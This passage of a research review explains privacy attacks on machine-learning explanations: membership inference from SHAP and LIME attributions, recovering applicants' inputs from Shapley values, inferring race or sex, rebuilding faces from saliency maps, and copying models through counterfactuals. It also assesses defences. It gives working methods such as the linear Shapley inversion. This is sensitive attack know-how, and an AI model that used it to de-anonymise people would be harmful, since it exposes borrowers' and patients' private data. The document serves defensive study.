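A large Λ suggests membership. Suppose Petra's attribution has a variance of around 2 in models that learned from her file and around 5 in models that did not. A value of 2.1 from the bank's model is then strong evidence that it learned from her file, even if half of the bank's new customers also score below 2.1. Huang and colleagues also ran the test using the attribution's overall size (the sum of the absolute values) instead of its variance, and this usually worked better.

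The attacks targeted vision transformers, a type of image model, that had been pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller one. The attacker tried to identify the pictures used in fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, a version of the photograph set with ten categories, the attacks used attributions that multiply each input by its gradient. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the old single cut-off found 0.12% of members, about what guessing would find. The calibrated variance test found 2.5% and the calibrated size test 9.3%. The AUC rose only from 0.56 to 0.64, so an evaluation based on averages would not have shown most of the change.

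The results varied a lot between datasets and explanation methods. At the same false-positive rate, the size test identified about 20% of members on food photographs, with large swings between runs, and 0.9% on traffic signs. A fast approximation of SHAP leaked much less than plain gradients, exposing between 0.2% and 0.6% of members on each of the five datasets.

Huang and colleagues also compared their attack with a calibrated attack based on the model's error, which needs the true answer. On CIFAR-10, their attack found 9.3% of members and the error-based attack found 5.4%. This is some of the better evidence that an explanation can add useful information to an attack, because the two attacks differ mainly in the signal they use. But the comparison covers only one model, one dataset and one kind of attribution, and they did not test whether combining the two signals would work better.

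They then repeated the fine-tuning with differential privacy, adding noise during training at four strengths, with epsilon from 0.5 to 8 (lower is stricter). The attacks did about as well as guessing, except for slight success on CIFAR-10 at the loosest settings, and the models kept most of their accuracy. But noise added during fine-tuning does not protect people whose data was in the pretraining set. Huang and colleagues also did not examine whether the explanations were still useful, which is what matters to somebody like Dana.

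### DeepLeak and its repairs

In January 2026 Ben Hmida and colleagues published the widest comparison so far, covering 15 explanation methods on the two photograph datasets and the traffic sign dataset. Their attacker sees only the explanation, not the score or the predicted category.

Using the standard recipe for shadow models, this attacker found between 0.07% and 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker then took the non-members for training the attack from a different kind of data than the members, repeated the whole procedure with 20 random starting points, and kept the best. The share of members found rose to 10.4% for SmoothGrad, 10.3% for LIME and 5.0% for SHAP. On the traffic signs, SHAP reached 28.8%. So LIME and SmoothGrad seemed safe in the 2019 experiments mostly because the attack was weak.

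The headline result is that default settings leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier measurements showed, but on CIFAR-100 the attack did worse than the strongest version of Liu and colleagues' attack for five of the seven methods that both tested. Some of the set-up also favours the attacker. The attack keeps the best of 20 runs, which is reasonable for an audit of worst-case leakage but is not what a typical attacker would get. By default, the attacker's training pictures were also part of the target's training set. With separate pictures, the figure for SmoothGrad fell to 5.7% and for LIME to 4.6%, while SHAP stayed at about 5%. If the members and non-members in the final test also differ in kind, the attack may partly be recognising the kind of picture rather than membership.

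Ben Hmida and colleagues trace the leaks to explanations that have a few extreme values, concentrate on few inputs, or change sharply when the input changes slightly. They are less clear about overfitting. They write in one passage that leakage correlates strongly with it, but when they raised the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new pictures from 45% to 80%, most methods, including SHAP, leaked almost as much as before. Leakage fell a lot only for Grad-CAM++, from 18.0% to 6.1%. If this holds elsewhere, a provider can't rely only on a model that generalizes well to prevent leaks.

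Three repairs have been proposed for methods that have no settings to adjust: clipping, masking and noise. Dana's SHAP numbers are +13 for card use, +9 for credit history, +6 for the missed payment and −2 for income. Clipping at 10 turns the +13 into +10, and masking everything smaller than 3 turns the −2 into 0. Adding random noise might then change the four numbers to +8.7, +10.4, +5.1 and +0.6. An outsider can infer less from these numbers, but credit history has now overtaken card use, so a notice that gave only the main reason would name credit history instead.

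For methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, DeepLeak searches for values that leak less. For images, this can mean explaining larger patches instead of fine detail. The table gives the share of training-set members the attacker identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate, before and after the repairs.

| Explanation method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Traffic signs, before | Traffic signs, after |
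|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 28.83% | 0.29% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 21.52% | 0.13% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.38% | 0.84% | 6.31% | 0.76% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.88% | 0.34% | 43.52% | 15.88% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report an overall reduction of 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

The 3.3% figure uses stability as its measure of usefulness, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They also considered measuring whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, but dropped this measure because its values were erratic. Stability is a weak substitute, because a bank that sent every applicant the same four numbers would have perfectly stable explanations. So the 3.3% does not show that repaired explanations still give the true reasons, and Dana's example suggests that they sometimes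 will not.

Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs also come without a formal guarantee. Under differential privacy, a provider calculates how far any one record could change the output and adds enough noise to hide a change of that size from every possible attacker. DeepLeak instead tries various amounts of clipping and noise, runs its own attack and keeps the settings under which that attack fails. A better attack may still succeed. The standard attack found only about 0.4% of members through LIME, which might have suggested that LIME hardly needed a repair, but the paper's stronger attack found more. Adding fresh noise to every answer also leaves a weakness, because an outsider who asks the same question 100 times and averages the replies removes nine-tenths of the noise.

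In the same comparison, differentially private training lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5% to 10% and did not always stop the attack. On the traffic sign data, the attacker could still use LIME explanations to find 18.5% of members when epsilon was 9, a guarantee loose enough to allow this.

### Charts that contain the training records

Nearly all of this work concerns images. The study by Müssener and colleagues, which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) added to its repository in July 2026, instead uses a table of about 30,000 census income records and another of about 1,100 heart patients. The models were decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and small neural networks. The abstract describes a comparison of SHAP, LIME and DiCE (a tool that generates counterfactuals), but the experiments leave out LIME, so they don't test whether it leaks information about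 tabular data.

Their attack on SHAP was highly accurate for every model and every version of the data, and it needs no statistics. It works only if the provider has published a SHAP dependence plot, a common chart with one dot for each training record. The dot's horizontal position is the person's value for an input, such as card use, and its vertical position is the SHAP number for that input. An outsider who has Petra's details and her SHAP numbers checks whether each input value and its SHAP number appear together as a dot in the matching chart. Exact SHAP values are almost unique to a person, so a full set of matches nearly always means she was in the data.

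This leak differs from the one Shokri and colleagues measured because the chart contains the training records in a lightly disguised form. A table with few columns therefore offers no protection, and the model does not have to overfit. As a simple remedy, a bank can keep such charts internal or publish an average curve over large groups. Rounding the values should also help, since the attack depends on exact matches.

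A related chart, the individual conditional expectation plot, has one line per training record, showing how that person's score would change with one input. From these plots, Müssener and colleagues recovered a large share of the complete training records when the model was a neural network, few with a random forest, and none with a decision tree, whose scores were all 0 or 1 and so could not distinguish one person from another. They also inferred whether a record was in the training data, with above 60% accuracy in every test, when DiCE was set to return real training records as its counterfactuals.

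The membership results in this study are accuracies on samples in which half the records were members. For the census table, they do not show how many people an outsider would wrongly identify as members when most people on the list were never in the data.

Publishing a simplified copy of a whole model may similarly reveal who was in the training data. Allana and colleagues report a study by Naretto and colleagues in which membership inference worked better on such copies than on the original models, especially when the original was overfitted.

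### From pictures to credit and medical files

Of the nine membership studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, four attack ordinary feature attributions. The three of these that followed Shokri and colleagues all used images, as did the 2024 attacks on fine-tuned models. A bank's model probably has far fewer inputs than these image models and a smaller gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data. A small photograph in these datasets has 3,072 inputs, while a loan application may have thirty. DeepLeak's models were right on almost 100% of their training pictures but on only 45% to 77% of new ones. A lender would notice such a gap because it would lose money on the model's wrong predictions about new applicants.

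The data at Dana's bank, with 40,000 past borrowers, a few dozen inputs and two outcomes, looks much more like the census and diabetes tables, where the attack of Shokri and colleagues did no better than chance. Dana's letter has only four rounded numbers, while an explanation of a photograph can have thousands of precise ones. To test whether Petra was in the data, the outsider would also need her application roughly as it was when she borrowed, including the card balance, and would have to get the bank to score and explain it again.

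Attributions have not been shown to be safe for credit data. Shokri and colleagues got their chance-level results on narrow tables in 2019, using an attack with a single cut-off and scoring it by average accuracy. The same single cut-off also did about as well as guessing on CIFAR-10, but Huang and colleagues found 9% of the members by calibrating the test to each record. None of the studies described here has run a calibrated attack on attributions from an ordinary credit table. Average accuracy could also hide the people most at risk. Oksuz and colleagues note that studies repeatedly find more leakage for outliers, and a borrower with a rare combination of job, age and debts is an outlier even in a table with thirty columns.

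The risk varies across medical data. A model that uses age, blood pressure and a dozen test results resembles the census table. A model that uses thousands of diagnosis and procedure codes resembles the Texas hospital stays, one of the two datasets on which gradients revealed members of the training data in the first experiments. For medical data, the number of features and the degree of overfitting are better guides to the risk than whether the data consists of images or table rows.

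## How an explanation reveals the record of the person it is about

Someone who gets hold of Dana's letter can sometimes work out details of her application that the letter does not state. Attacks on the bank's 40,000 training records do not threaten her, because she has never borrowed from the bank.

People tend to guard an explanation less carefully than the application behind it. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, point out that companies send explanations to outside service providers to check the model for errors and bias, and that customers may share them on social media. Some reports, such as one in a demonstration of IBM's explanation toolkit, print the person's inputs next to the attributions, so anyone who sees the report can read them. Even when a report shows only the attributions, an attacker can often use them to infer the inputs.

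### Working back from a Shapley value

The leak is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Changing one input then moves the score by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. SHAP's averaging over orders makes no difference, and the Shapley value is simply

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

In a linear model, the Shapley value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the person's value and x̄ᵢ the average. Suppose a phone company's model takes 0.5 points off a customer's score for every missed payment, and the average customer has missed 3. Lena asks why the company refused her, and her report gives missed payments a Shapley value of −1. Then −0.5 · (x − 3) = −1, so x − 3 = 2, and Lena has missed 5 payments.

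The score alone would not have revealed Lena's record. If her score is 2 points below average, she might have missed a lot of payments, have a low income, or both. The report splits those 2 points among the inputs, which gives a separate equation for each input with only one unknown.

An outsider usually doesn't know the weights and averages, but can work them out from explanations of records they already have. Toma (當麻) proved in the Japanese study *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策* that the outsider can then recover the person's record exactly. The proof assumes that the model is linear, that the Shapley values are exact, and that the outsider has the Shapley values for more known records than the model has inputs. For a model with 30 inputs, 31 records are enough. No weight can be zero, because an input that the model ignores always gets a Shapley value of zero, whatever the person's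 record contains.

Oksuz and colleagues, who summarise a 2024 conference paper by Toma and Hiroaki Kikuchi with the same result, note that commercial services generally return approximate Shapley values. Google's service, for example, averages over at most 50 of the possible orders of adding the features. This is less of an obstacle for a linear model, because every order gives the same answer. Many credit scorecards are linear in the log-odds of default, so the arithmetic applies to them too if the lender explains the log-odds.

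Dana's bank uses a more complicated model, in which her card use adds 6 or 20 points depending on whether her credit history has already changed. Her card use can't be recovered from the +13 with a single equation. An outsider could only estimate it from all her numbers together.

### Reports from Google, Microsoft and IBM

Luo and colleagues measured how accurate such estimates are. They trained four kinds of model on six public datasets, including data on credit card customers, census incomes and diabetic patients, and obtained Shapley values from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM's toolkit. They rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1, so an average error of 0.1 is a tenth of the input's range, or eight years for ages between 18 and 98.

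Researchers considered two outsiders who can each query the service and have another person's report. The first also has records of similar people, as a rival bank would, and trains a small neural network to turn explanations back into inputs. With 100 queries, this outsider's estimates were off by 0.1 on average. The second has no such records and sends in random made-up ones. This outsider estimated at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 0.14.

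On the census data, with a neural network on Google's service, the first outsider's error was 0.077, compared with 0.193 for drawing each value at random from the similar records. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since always guessing the typical value does better. But that can at best halve the error, to about 0.097, which is still higher than the attack's. Luo and colleagues did not measure what an outsider could recover from the score alone, so how much more the explanation reveals is unknown. One score can't determine 14 inputs, though, and the explanation probably accounts for most of the gain.

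Neural networks were generally the most exposed, followed by support-vector machines. Both tend to respond smoothly to changes in the inputs. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine 100 small decision trees, were harder to invert. The table shows the second outsider's results on the credit card data after 1,000 queries.

| Model | IBM | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 64% | 69% | 80% |
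| Random forest | 39% | 40% | 59% |
| Boosted trees | 38% | 34% | 45% |

Luo and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they are the share of inputs for which the attack made an estimate. It made one when the input values of the random records with a similar Shapley value were close enough together. An 80% in the table therefore does not mean that the outsider got 80% of the inputs right.

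The inputs that influenced the model's output most were the easiest to recover. On the credit card data, the first outsider's error was 0.06 for the input most correlated with the model's output and 0.28 for one that hardly correlated with it. This is bad for loan applicants, because the details that led to a rejection are the ones the report reveals most accurately.

There is a general reason to expect this. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the values follow bell curves, the information that a Shapley value carries about its input is

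I = ½ · log₂(σₛ² / σₑ²)

where σₛ² is how much the Shapley value varies from person to person and σₑ² is how much random error its calculation adds. If the first is 16 times the second, I is 2 bits, about as much as learning which quarter of all customers the person falls into. Only an explanation made entirely of noise would carry none. This doesn't prove that an outsider can recover the exact input, and the revised version of the paper relies on experiments where the original had a theorem with a faulty proof.

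It is less clear whether other attributions leak as much. Luo and colleagues ran their first attack on LIME and got an error of 0.188, hardly better than guessing. Toma's attack did recover inputs from LIME on three datasets, counting an input as recovered if the category was right or the number was within a set tolerance. When the number of known records rose from 100 to 1,600, the share of inputs recovered rose from 65% to 77% for Shapley values and from 62% to 83% for LIME. LIME may take more data to invert, but a provider shouldn't count on it being safer.

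### Race and sex

An outsider may want just one fact about a person, such as their race. If race is an input to the model, the attribution for race can be enough to reveal it. For example, suppose a linear model gives a yes/no input a weight of 0.4, and 30% of people have a "yes". Everyone with a "yes" then gets an attribution of +0.28 for that input, and everyone else gets −0.12.

In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tested this attack on neural networks, using census, criminal justice, law school and credit card data and four attribution methods. They also repeated the attack after removing race and sex from the data. Other inputs, perhaps occupation or neighbourhood, can act as proxies for the missing ones, so their attributions could still reveal a person's race or sex.

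They scored the attack by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged people who belonged to the group with the share of the group that the attack flagged. They compared the results with those of an earlier study that had the same set-up but used only the model's predictions. The table gives averages over the four datasets and, for attributions, over the four methods.

| What the outsider infers | From attributions | From predictions alone |
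|---|---|---|
| Race, when it is an input | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sex, when it is an input | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Race, after its removal | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sex, after its removal | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In Duddu and Boutet's results, attributions revealed more than predictions only when race or sex was an input. When it was removed, an outsider learned about as much from the predictions as from the attributions, and combining the two did not help the attack. Duddu and Boutet still conclude that attributions are the stronger source in both situations, and Oksuz and colleagues repeat this in their review.

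Even a score of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. In the credit card data, the larger sex group makes up about 60% of the records, so an outsider who puts everybody in that group scores 0.75. After sex was removed from the inputs, the attack scored between 0.72 and 0.74. On the census data, the attack scored 0.82 to 0.85 for sex, compared with 0.80 from predictions alone. Removing race or sex from the inputs therefore protects against this leak, but it does nothing about what the predictions reveal.

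### Faces from saliency maps

For a photograph, the attribution is usually a saliency map, which shades each part of the picture by how much it affected the model's output. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to rebuild the photograph from the map. In their main test, a model judged which of six emotions a face showed, as a system for spotting drowsy drivers or bored students might. The outsider had the model's six confidence values and the map, perhaps from a data breach, and trained a network on other pictures to redraw the face from them. The researchers then tested whether a separate face recogniser could identify the person from the redrawn face.

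The faces redrawn from the six confidence values alone were poor and looked much alike. Adding saliency maps let the recogniser identify the right person up to 33 times as often. The ratio is so large partly because six numbers about an emotion carry very little information about whose face it is. In another test, the model identified celebrities, so its output already contained a lot of information about the person, and the map improved the result by a factor of 2.4 at most. The outsider's practice pictures also came from the same collection as the targets and probably showed many of the same people, which made the task easier than rebuilding a stranger's face.

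Maps that multiply each pixel by its gradient leaked the most, because they contain a distorted copy of the picture, much as Lena's Shapley value contains her missed payments. Plain gradients leaked less. Providing a map for every emotion, to show why the model did not choose the others, raised the gain from 33 times to as much as 39. Withholding the maps did not remove the risk, because an outsider could train a stand-in model, use it to guess what the map would have looked like, and name the right person up to 2.15 times as often as from the predictions alone.

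### Protecting the report

Luo and colleagues, Duddu and Boutet, and Zhao and colleagues all ran their attacks on records that the model had not learned from, so protecting the training data does not prevent them. Differentially private training protects the people whose records trained the model, but the outsider in Lena's case can use the −0.5 wherever it came from. Even if the company had agreed on it in a meeting, with no training data, her report would still reveal five missed payments. Luo and colleagues tried dropout, a training technique that discourages memorisation, and it mostly made the recovery more accurate. They suggest that dropout makes the model respond more smoothly, which makes its inputs easier to recover. Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy of the emotion model made no difference to their attack.

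The protection has to apply to the report, and the simplest measure is to show fewer attributions. If Dana's letter covers four of thirty inputs, an outsider can recover at most those four directly, but those four are no safer than before. When Luo and colleagues released only the most important fifth of the Shapley values on the census data, the error in recovering those inputs was 0.082, against 0.091 for the full set.

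Leaving out a single number may not hide it, because Shapley values add up to the gap between the person's score and the reference. If Dana's letter gave the 38%, the 12% and every value except the one for income, anybody could add 13, 9 and 6 to get 28, compare that with the gap of 26, and see that the missing value is −2. The bank would have to leave out several values or combine them into one figure. Rounding also protects less than it seems to. When Luo and colleagues rounded each Shapley value to one of only five, ten or twenty levels, the first outsider did about as well as before. With 14 inputs, even five levels allow about six billion different reports, so two people will rarely get the same one.

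Fewer numbers also make the letter less useful to Dana. The bank could give her the full report if it kept the report away from everyone else. Oksuz and colleagues recommend requiring a login for stored reports, giving access only to staff who need it, encrypting the reports, logging who has looked at them, and limiting how long the provider keeps them. The bank should protect its archive of explanations as carefully as its archive of applications. Removing names is not enough, because inputs recovered from an explanation may still identify the person.

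Retention limits are a problem, though, if Dana needs the report as evidence. If the bank deletes it after three months and she finds the mistake in her credit history after six, nobody can check whether the reasons in her letter were the ones the model produced. The bank could keep the report until the period for challenging the decision has passed. None of these measures helps once Dana has forwarded the letter, so the bank could also give her a short version to share, without the numbers, and warn her that the full letter reveals more than it appears to.

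The third defence is to add noise to the report. In Lena's case, an error of 0.5 in the Shapley value shifts the outsider's estimate by 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 missed payment. For an input with a weight of only 0.05, the same error shifts the estimate by 10 units. Equal noise therefore protects unimportant inputs much better than important ones. Adding more noise to the important ones would obscure the main reasons for the refusal.

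Adding noise to meet a formal privacy guarantee runs into the same problem. Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy for the explained record would require any two applicants to get nearly indistinguishable explanations, which would explain nothing. Existing methods mostly protect other data. Toma and Kikuchi (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk from DPGD-Explain Model Explanations*, tested one that guarantees privacy for the reference records from which the provider computes the explanation. On the census data, the attack on the explained record did worse than it did without noise but better than random guessing at every setting they tried. The noise also made the explanations worse. For a film review that contained the words "awful" and "worst", the method without noise marked both as signs of a negative review, but with noise at an epsilon of 10, a weak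 guarantee, it no longer picked them out properly.

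## How counterfactual explanations reveal training records and the model

An outsider could work out Lena's missed payments because her report gave a number for each input. Counterfactual explanations don't contain these numbers, and the risk they pose to other people depends largely on where the alternative case comes from. Providers have good reason to favour them, because the CJEU suggested that telling CK what would have changed her result might be enough.

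### Invented cases and borrowed ones

One way to make a counterfactual is to alter the person's own record until the decision flips. The software looks for the record c that minimises

loss(f(c), approval) + λ · distance(x, c)

where x is Dana's application. The loss is large while the model still refuses c, the distance grows as c moves away from what Dana submitted, and λ sets how much closeness counts. A method called SCFE works like this. So does the gradient version of DiCE, which returns several counterfactuals at once and favours sets that differ from one another.

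The resulting records are invented and can be absurd. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) shows two that DiCE produced for a 33-year-old woman whom a model had placed in the lower of two income groups. The model would have placed her in the higher group if she had a doctorate and a capital gain of $33,703 and worked one hour less a week, or if she had a different job, a capital gain of $99,985 and a capital loss of $4,333.

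Real records avoid this problem because somebody has that combination of age, job and income. DiCE-kdtree, another DiCE mode, returns a whole approved record from the training data that is close to the applicant's. Another method, NICE, finds the nearest such record and copies its values into the applicant's record one at a time until the decision changes.

Suppose the nearest approved record to Dana's is Petra's, and Petra used 45% of her card limit. NICE copies that figure into Dana's application, the model approves it, and the lender's letter advises Dana to stay under 45%. SCFE might also have produced 45%, and Dana could not tell which method was used. One figure does not identify Petra, but several values from her record could.

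### Putting a name to the case

Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call this an explanation linkage attack in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*. Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, gives the example of Lisa, a single 21-year-old woman in Brussels who earns $50,000. A lender refuses her credit and bases its explanation on Fiona, a similar person whom the model accepted. The lender tells Lisa that she would have got the credit if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more.

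Lisa adds those changes to her own details and gets a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp earning $60,000. If she also has a list of the people in the data with their ages and cities, perhaps from an electoral roll, and Fiona is the only woman who fits, she learns Fiona's salary. She also learns that Fiona is single, because Lisa is single and the explanation didn't change that detail. None of the identifying details is secret. Goethals cites an estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of US citizens.

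The attack makes the strong assumption that the outsider has the names and public details of everyone in the data. It also assumes that every value in the case comes from one person. If the lender had used NICE, the value "single" might have come from Lisa's own record, and her conclusion about Fiona would have been a guess.

Goethals and her co-authors propose a remedy based on k-anonymity, a rule that at least k people must share any released combination of identifying details. For example, the lender could tell Lisa about women aged 22 to 27 in Antwerp or Ghent instead of a 24-year-old in Antwerp. Broadening only the explanations kept their quality higher than broadening the whole dataset did. But broader advice is less reliable, since the model might still refuse a 22-year-old in Ghent. The paper introduces a score called pureness to measure how well a broadened explanation holds. The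 loss of quality is larger for minority groups. A lender with only three customers over 80, for instance, has to widen the ranges a lot to hide one of them.

*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports a test of the weakest version, with k set to 2. In most cases it protected sensitive details better, but it greatly reduced the share of counterfactuals that still flipped the decision. When DiCE had generated the counterfactuals, attacks that matched the results against a wider population still often succeeded. A group of two also gives little protection, because if both people earn $60,000, an outsider learns Fiona's salary without knowing which of them she is.

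### What a pile of counterfactuals gives away

Babaei, Wang and colleagues counted how often counterfactuals reproduce a training record exactly (*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, 2026). They ran four generators on four tables of personal data. Two cover incomes (Adult and the larger, newer ACS), one covers criminal defendants in Florida (Compas), and one covers applicants for home equity lines of credit (HELOC).

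They then tested an outsider who cannot query the model at all. This outsider has collected counterfactuals that the provider gave to other customers, between 1,443 and 10,000 of them depending on the dataset, and holds 500 records of similar people. The outsider runs six existing attacks designed for synthetic data and combines their verdicts. Most of these ask whether a candidate's record lies unusually close to the pile. One of them, for example, computes

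A(x) = p(x | pile) / p(x | population)

and treats a high ratio as a sign that x was in the training data. The table gives the average number of training records that each counterfactual matched exactly, and the AUC of the combined attack.

| Generator | Source of the counterfactual | Matches, Compas | AUC, Compas | Matches, Adult | AUC, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE-kdtree | A whole training record | 3.45 | 0.624 | 1.22 | 0.509 |
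| NICE | Values from a training record | 3.02 | 0.615 | 0.76 | 0.514 |
| DiCE-gradient | The person's own record, altered | 0.001 | 0.602 | 0 | 0.512 |
| SCFE | The person's own record, altered | 0 | 0.694 | 0 | 0.513 |

The average of 3.45 matches on Compas means that several defendants share the same eight values, which gives each of them some privacy. DiCE-kdtree's average of 1.01 on the ACS data is worse for privacy, because nearly every counterfactual it returned belonged to exactly one person. NICE matched almost nobody on HELOC, because it blends the values of two people, and a blend across 23 inputs rarely matches a third person.

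Babaei and colleagues conclude that their attack works better on counterfactuals taken from real records, and does little better than guessing on those made by altering records. This does not hold on Compas, where SCFE, which only alters records, gave the highest AUC in the study (0.694), and the gradient version of DiCE was close behind the two methods that use real records. On Adult and ACS, all four generators scored near 0.51, so there was no real difference between them. The conclusion holds up best on HELOC, where DiCE-kdtree reached 0.534 and both altering methods fell just below 0.5.

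The Compas result may not show that counterfactuals leak training data. Before the test, the researchers removed non-members whose records matched a training record. Many people in Compas share all eight values, so this left mostly unusual profiles among the non-members, while the members still included the common ones. SCFE barely changed the Compas records it started from, so its counterfactuals are close to common profiles. An attack that flags records near the counterfactuals would therefore flag more members than non-members even if the model had memorised no training records.

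SCFE also changes each application only slightly, so anyone who collects the full counterfactual records has close copies of the applications. The membership test does not detect this leak because those applicants were not in the training data. Altering Dana's own record protects Petra, but the result is still mostly Dana's data, so the bank should send her only the values that changed.

The averages also hide the greater risk to a few people. On Adult, the combined attack on DiCE-kdtree found 3.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. One of its components, which measures only how close a candidate is to the released counterfactuals, found 8.2%, although its AUC was only 0.547. This fits how DiCE-kdtree works, since it releases some people's records unchanged and reveals almost nothing about the rest. An outsider who already knew part of a released record can read the remainder, which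 is a greater loss of privacy than learning that the person was a member.

Babaei and colleagues suggest giving everyone in a category the same few typical cases, so that an outsider can collect fewer cases. Dana would then get a case less like her own.

### How far away the nearest approval is

The distance between a person's record and its counterfactual can help an outsider infer whether that record was in the training data. A model that overfits pushes its decision boundary away from its training records, so people in the training data tend to need a bigger change before the decision flips. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) describes two membership attacks that use this difference. Both need only one counterfactual per person, and neither needs the person's true outcome, such as whether they repaid a loan. The simple attack flags anyone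 whose distance exceeds a cut-off. The calibrated attack first trains shadow models to learn which distances are normal for people outside the training data, then flags anyone whose distance would be unusual for that group.

The experiments used neural networks, each trained on 5,000 records from HELOC, Adult or a table of diabetic hospital patients. The calibrated attack worked best on HELOC with CCHVAE, a generator that searches a compressed representation of the data so that its counterfactuals look realistic. It had an AUC of 0.679 and found 5.13% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate. With the other two generators on HELOC, it found 3.7% and 1.4%. On Adult and the diabetes data, it found between 0.95% and 1.6%, where guessing would find 1%.

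Suppose an outsider has a list of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. At the HELOC rate, the attack correctly flags 51 of the 1,000 members and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 others. About 36% of the people it flags are members, compared with 10% of the whole list, so a flag makes it more likely that someone was in the training data but doesn't prove it.

The researchers got the 5.13% by reversing the test for CCHVAE, because members had *shorter* distances than non-members with that generator. They explain that generative models tend to produce records close to their training data, and that this can outweigh training's tendency to push the decision boundary away from members. An outsider would have to know which effect is stronger, perhaps from experiments on shadow models. Babaei and colleagues, who used the calibrated attack for comparison, describe the ordinary test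 backwards, treating a long distance as evidence against membership. If their code did the same, that may be why the attack scored slightly below chance in 12 of their 16 tests, and their own attack's advantage over it would be overstated.

The attack is also limited to people the model refuses, because Pawelczyk and colleagues generate counterfactuals only for them. Petra, whose risk score is 1%, would be approved and get no explanation. The past borrowers most exposed are the ones the bank would turn down today, many of whom probably defaulted.

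As with feature attributions, the attack's success depends on the number of inputs. On artificial data with linear models, members and non-members became easier to tell apart as the number of inputs rose from 100 into the thousands, and the calibrated attack began to outperform attacks that use the model's error on the true answer. With neural networks, making the model bigger did not help the attack at 50 inputs but helped it a great deal at 150. The three real tables each have fewer than 50 inputs.

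These tests do not show how much worse off people are than if the provider released only predictions. Oksuz and colleagues describe one study, by Ezzeddine and colleagues, that comes closer to measuring this. On a dataset of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, a membership attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them. That is a large gain, but it was measured only on one dataset and as average accuracy. A generator that adds noise under differential privacy would cap the success of any such attack, but would also lose some accuracy.

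### Copying the model

Counterfactuals are risky for the bank mainly because they lie close to the boundary between approval and refusal. From a yes or no, an outsider learns only which side of the boundary an application is on. If the model depended only on card use, an outsider would need about seven applications to find its threshold to the nearest percentage point from yes-or-no answers, halving the range each time. One closest counterfactual would reveal it immediately.

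Aïvodji and colleagues were the first to measure how much counterfactuals reveal about a model. They sent records to neural networks trained on Adult, Compas and a table of Taiwanese credit card holders, collected the prediction and a DiCE counterfactual for each record, and trained a copy on both. Each counterfactual gets the opposite prediction from the record it explains, so the copy was trained on equal numbers of each outcome.

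When the outsider had records from the same population, 1,000 queries produced copies that agreed with the original on about 94% of new cases for Adult, 93% for Compas and 98% for the card data. An outsider who knew only how each input was distributed on its own, such as the spread of ages, got about 93% on Adult. One who knew nothing and sent random values got about 85%. Knowing the original network's design made no real difference. Receiving several counterfactuals per query improved the copies.

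For comparison, they trained copies on predictions alone. Such a copy agreed with the original 81% of the time on Adult, using 8,059 queries, and 89% of the time on the card data, using 4,948. This comparison makes counterfactuals look better than they are. The copies trained on predictions were right about the true outcome 76.06% of the time on Adult and 77.86% on the card data. About 76% of people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and about 78% of the card holders did not default, so the copies had probably learned to give everybody the more common answer. If so, a copy that has learned nothing scores 81% on Adult, and the 85% from random values is only slightly better. The 93% is still serious, since it removes nearly two-thirds of the disagreement left by the copy trained on predictions. But a better copy trained on predictions would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

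Real lenders explain refusals but not approvals, which makes copying the model a little harder because all the counterfactuals lie just inside the approval side. A copier who treats them as ordinary approvals gets a boundary shifted towards the refusals, because training pushes it away from every approved record. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) introduces a training method that corrects for the shift. It relies on the counterfactuals being near the boundary, though they need not be the closest possible ones. The paper also derives how the copy's error falls as the number of counterfactuals grows, exactly for boundaries with a convex shape and with high probability for a common type of neural network. In DualCF, another attack that Oksuz and colleagues review, the copier requests the counterfactual of a counterfactual and so gets a point on each side of the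 boundary.

### Copies without errors

An attacker can copy some kinds of model perfectly. A decision tree compares inputs with fixed thresholds, such as card use above 45%, so the closest counterfactual to any record moves at least one value exactly to a threshold, which reveals that threshold. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) proves that an attack using these thresholds recovers a tree that gives the same answer as the original on every possible input. The attack also works on random forests, because any forest can be rewritten as one large tree.

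The number of queries depends on how many thresholds there are. If input i has sᵢ thresholds, the worst case in their analysis works out at

2 · (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1) … (sₘ + 1) − 1

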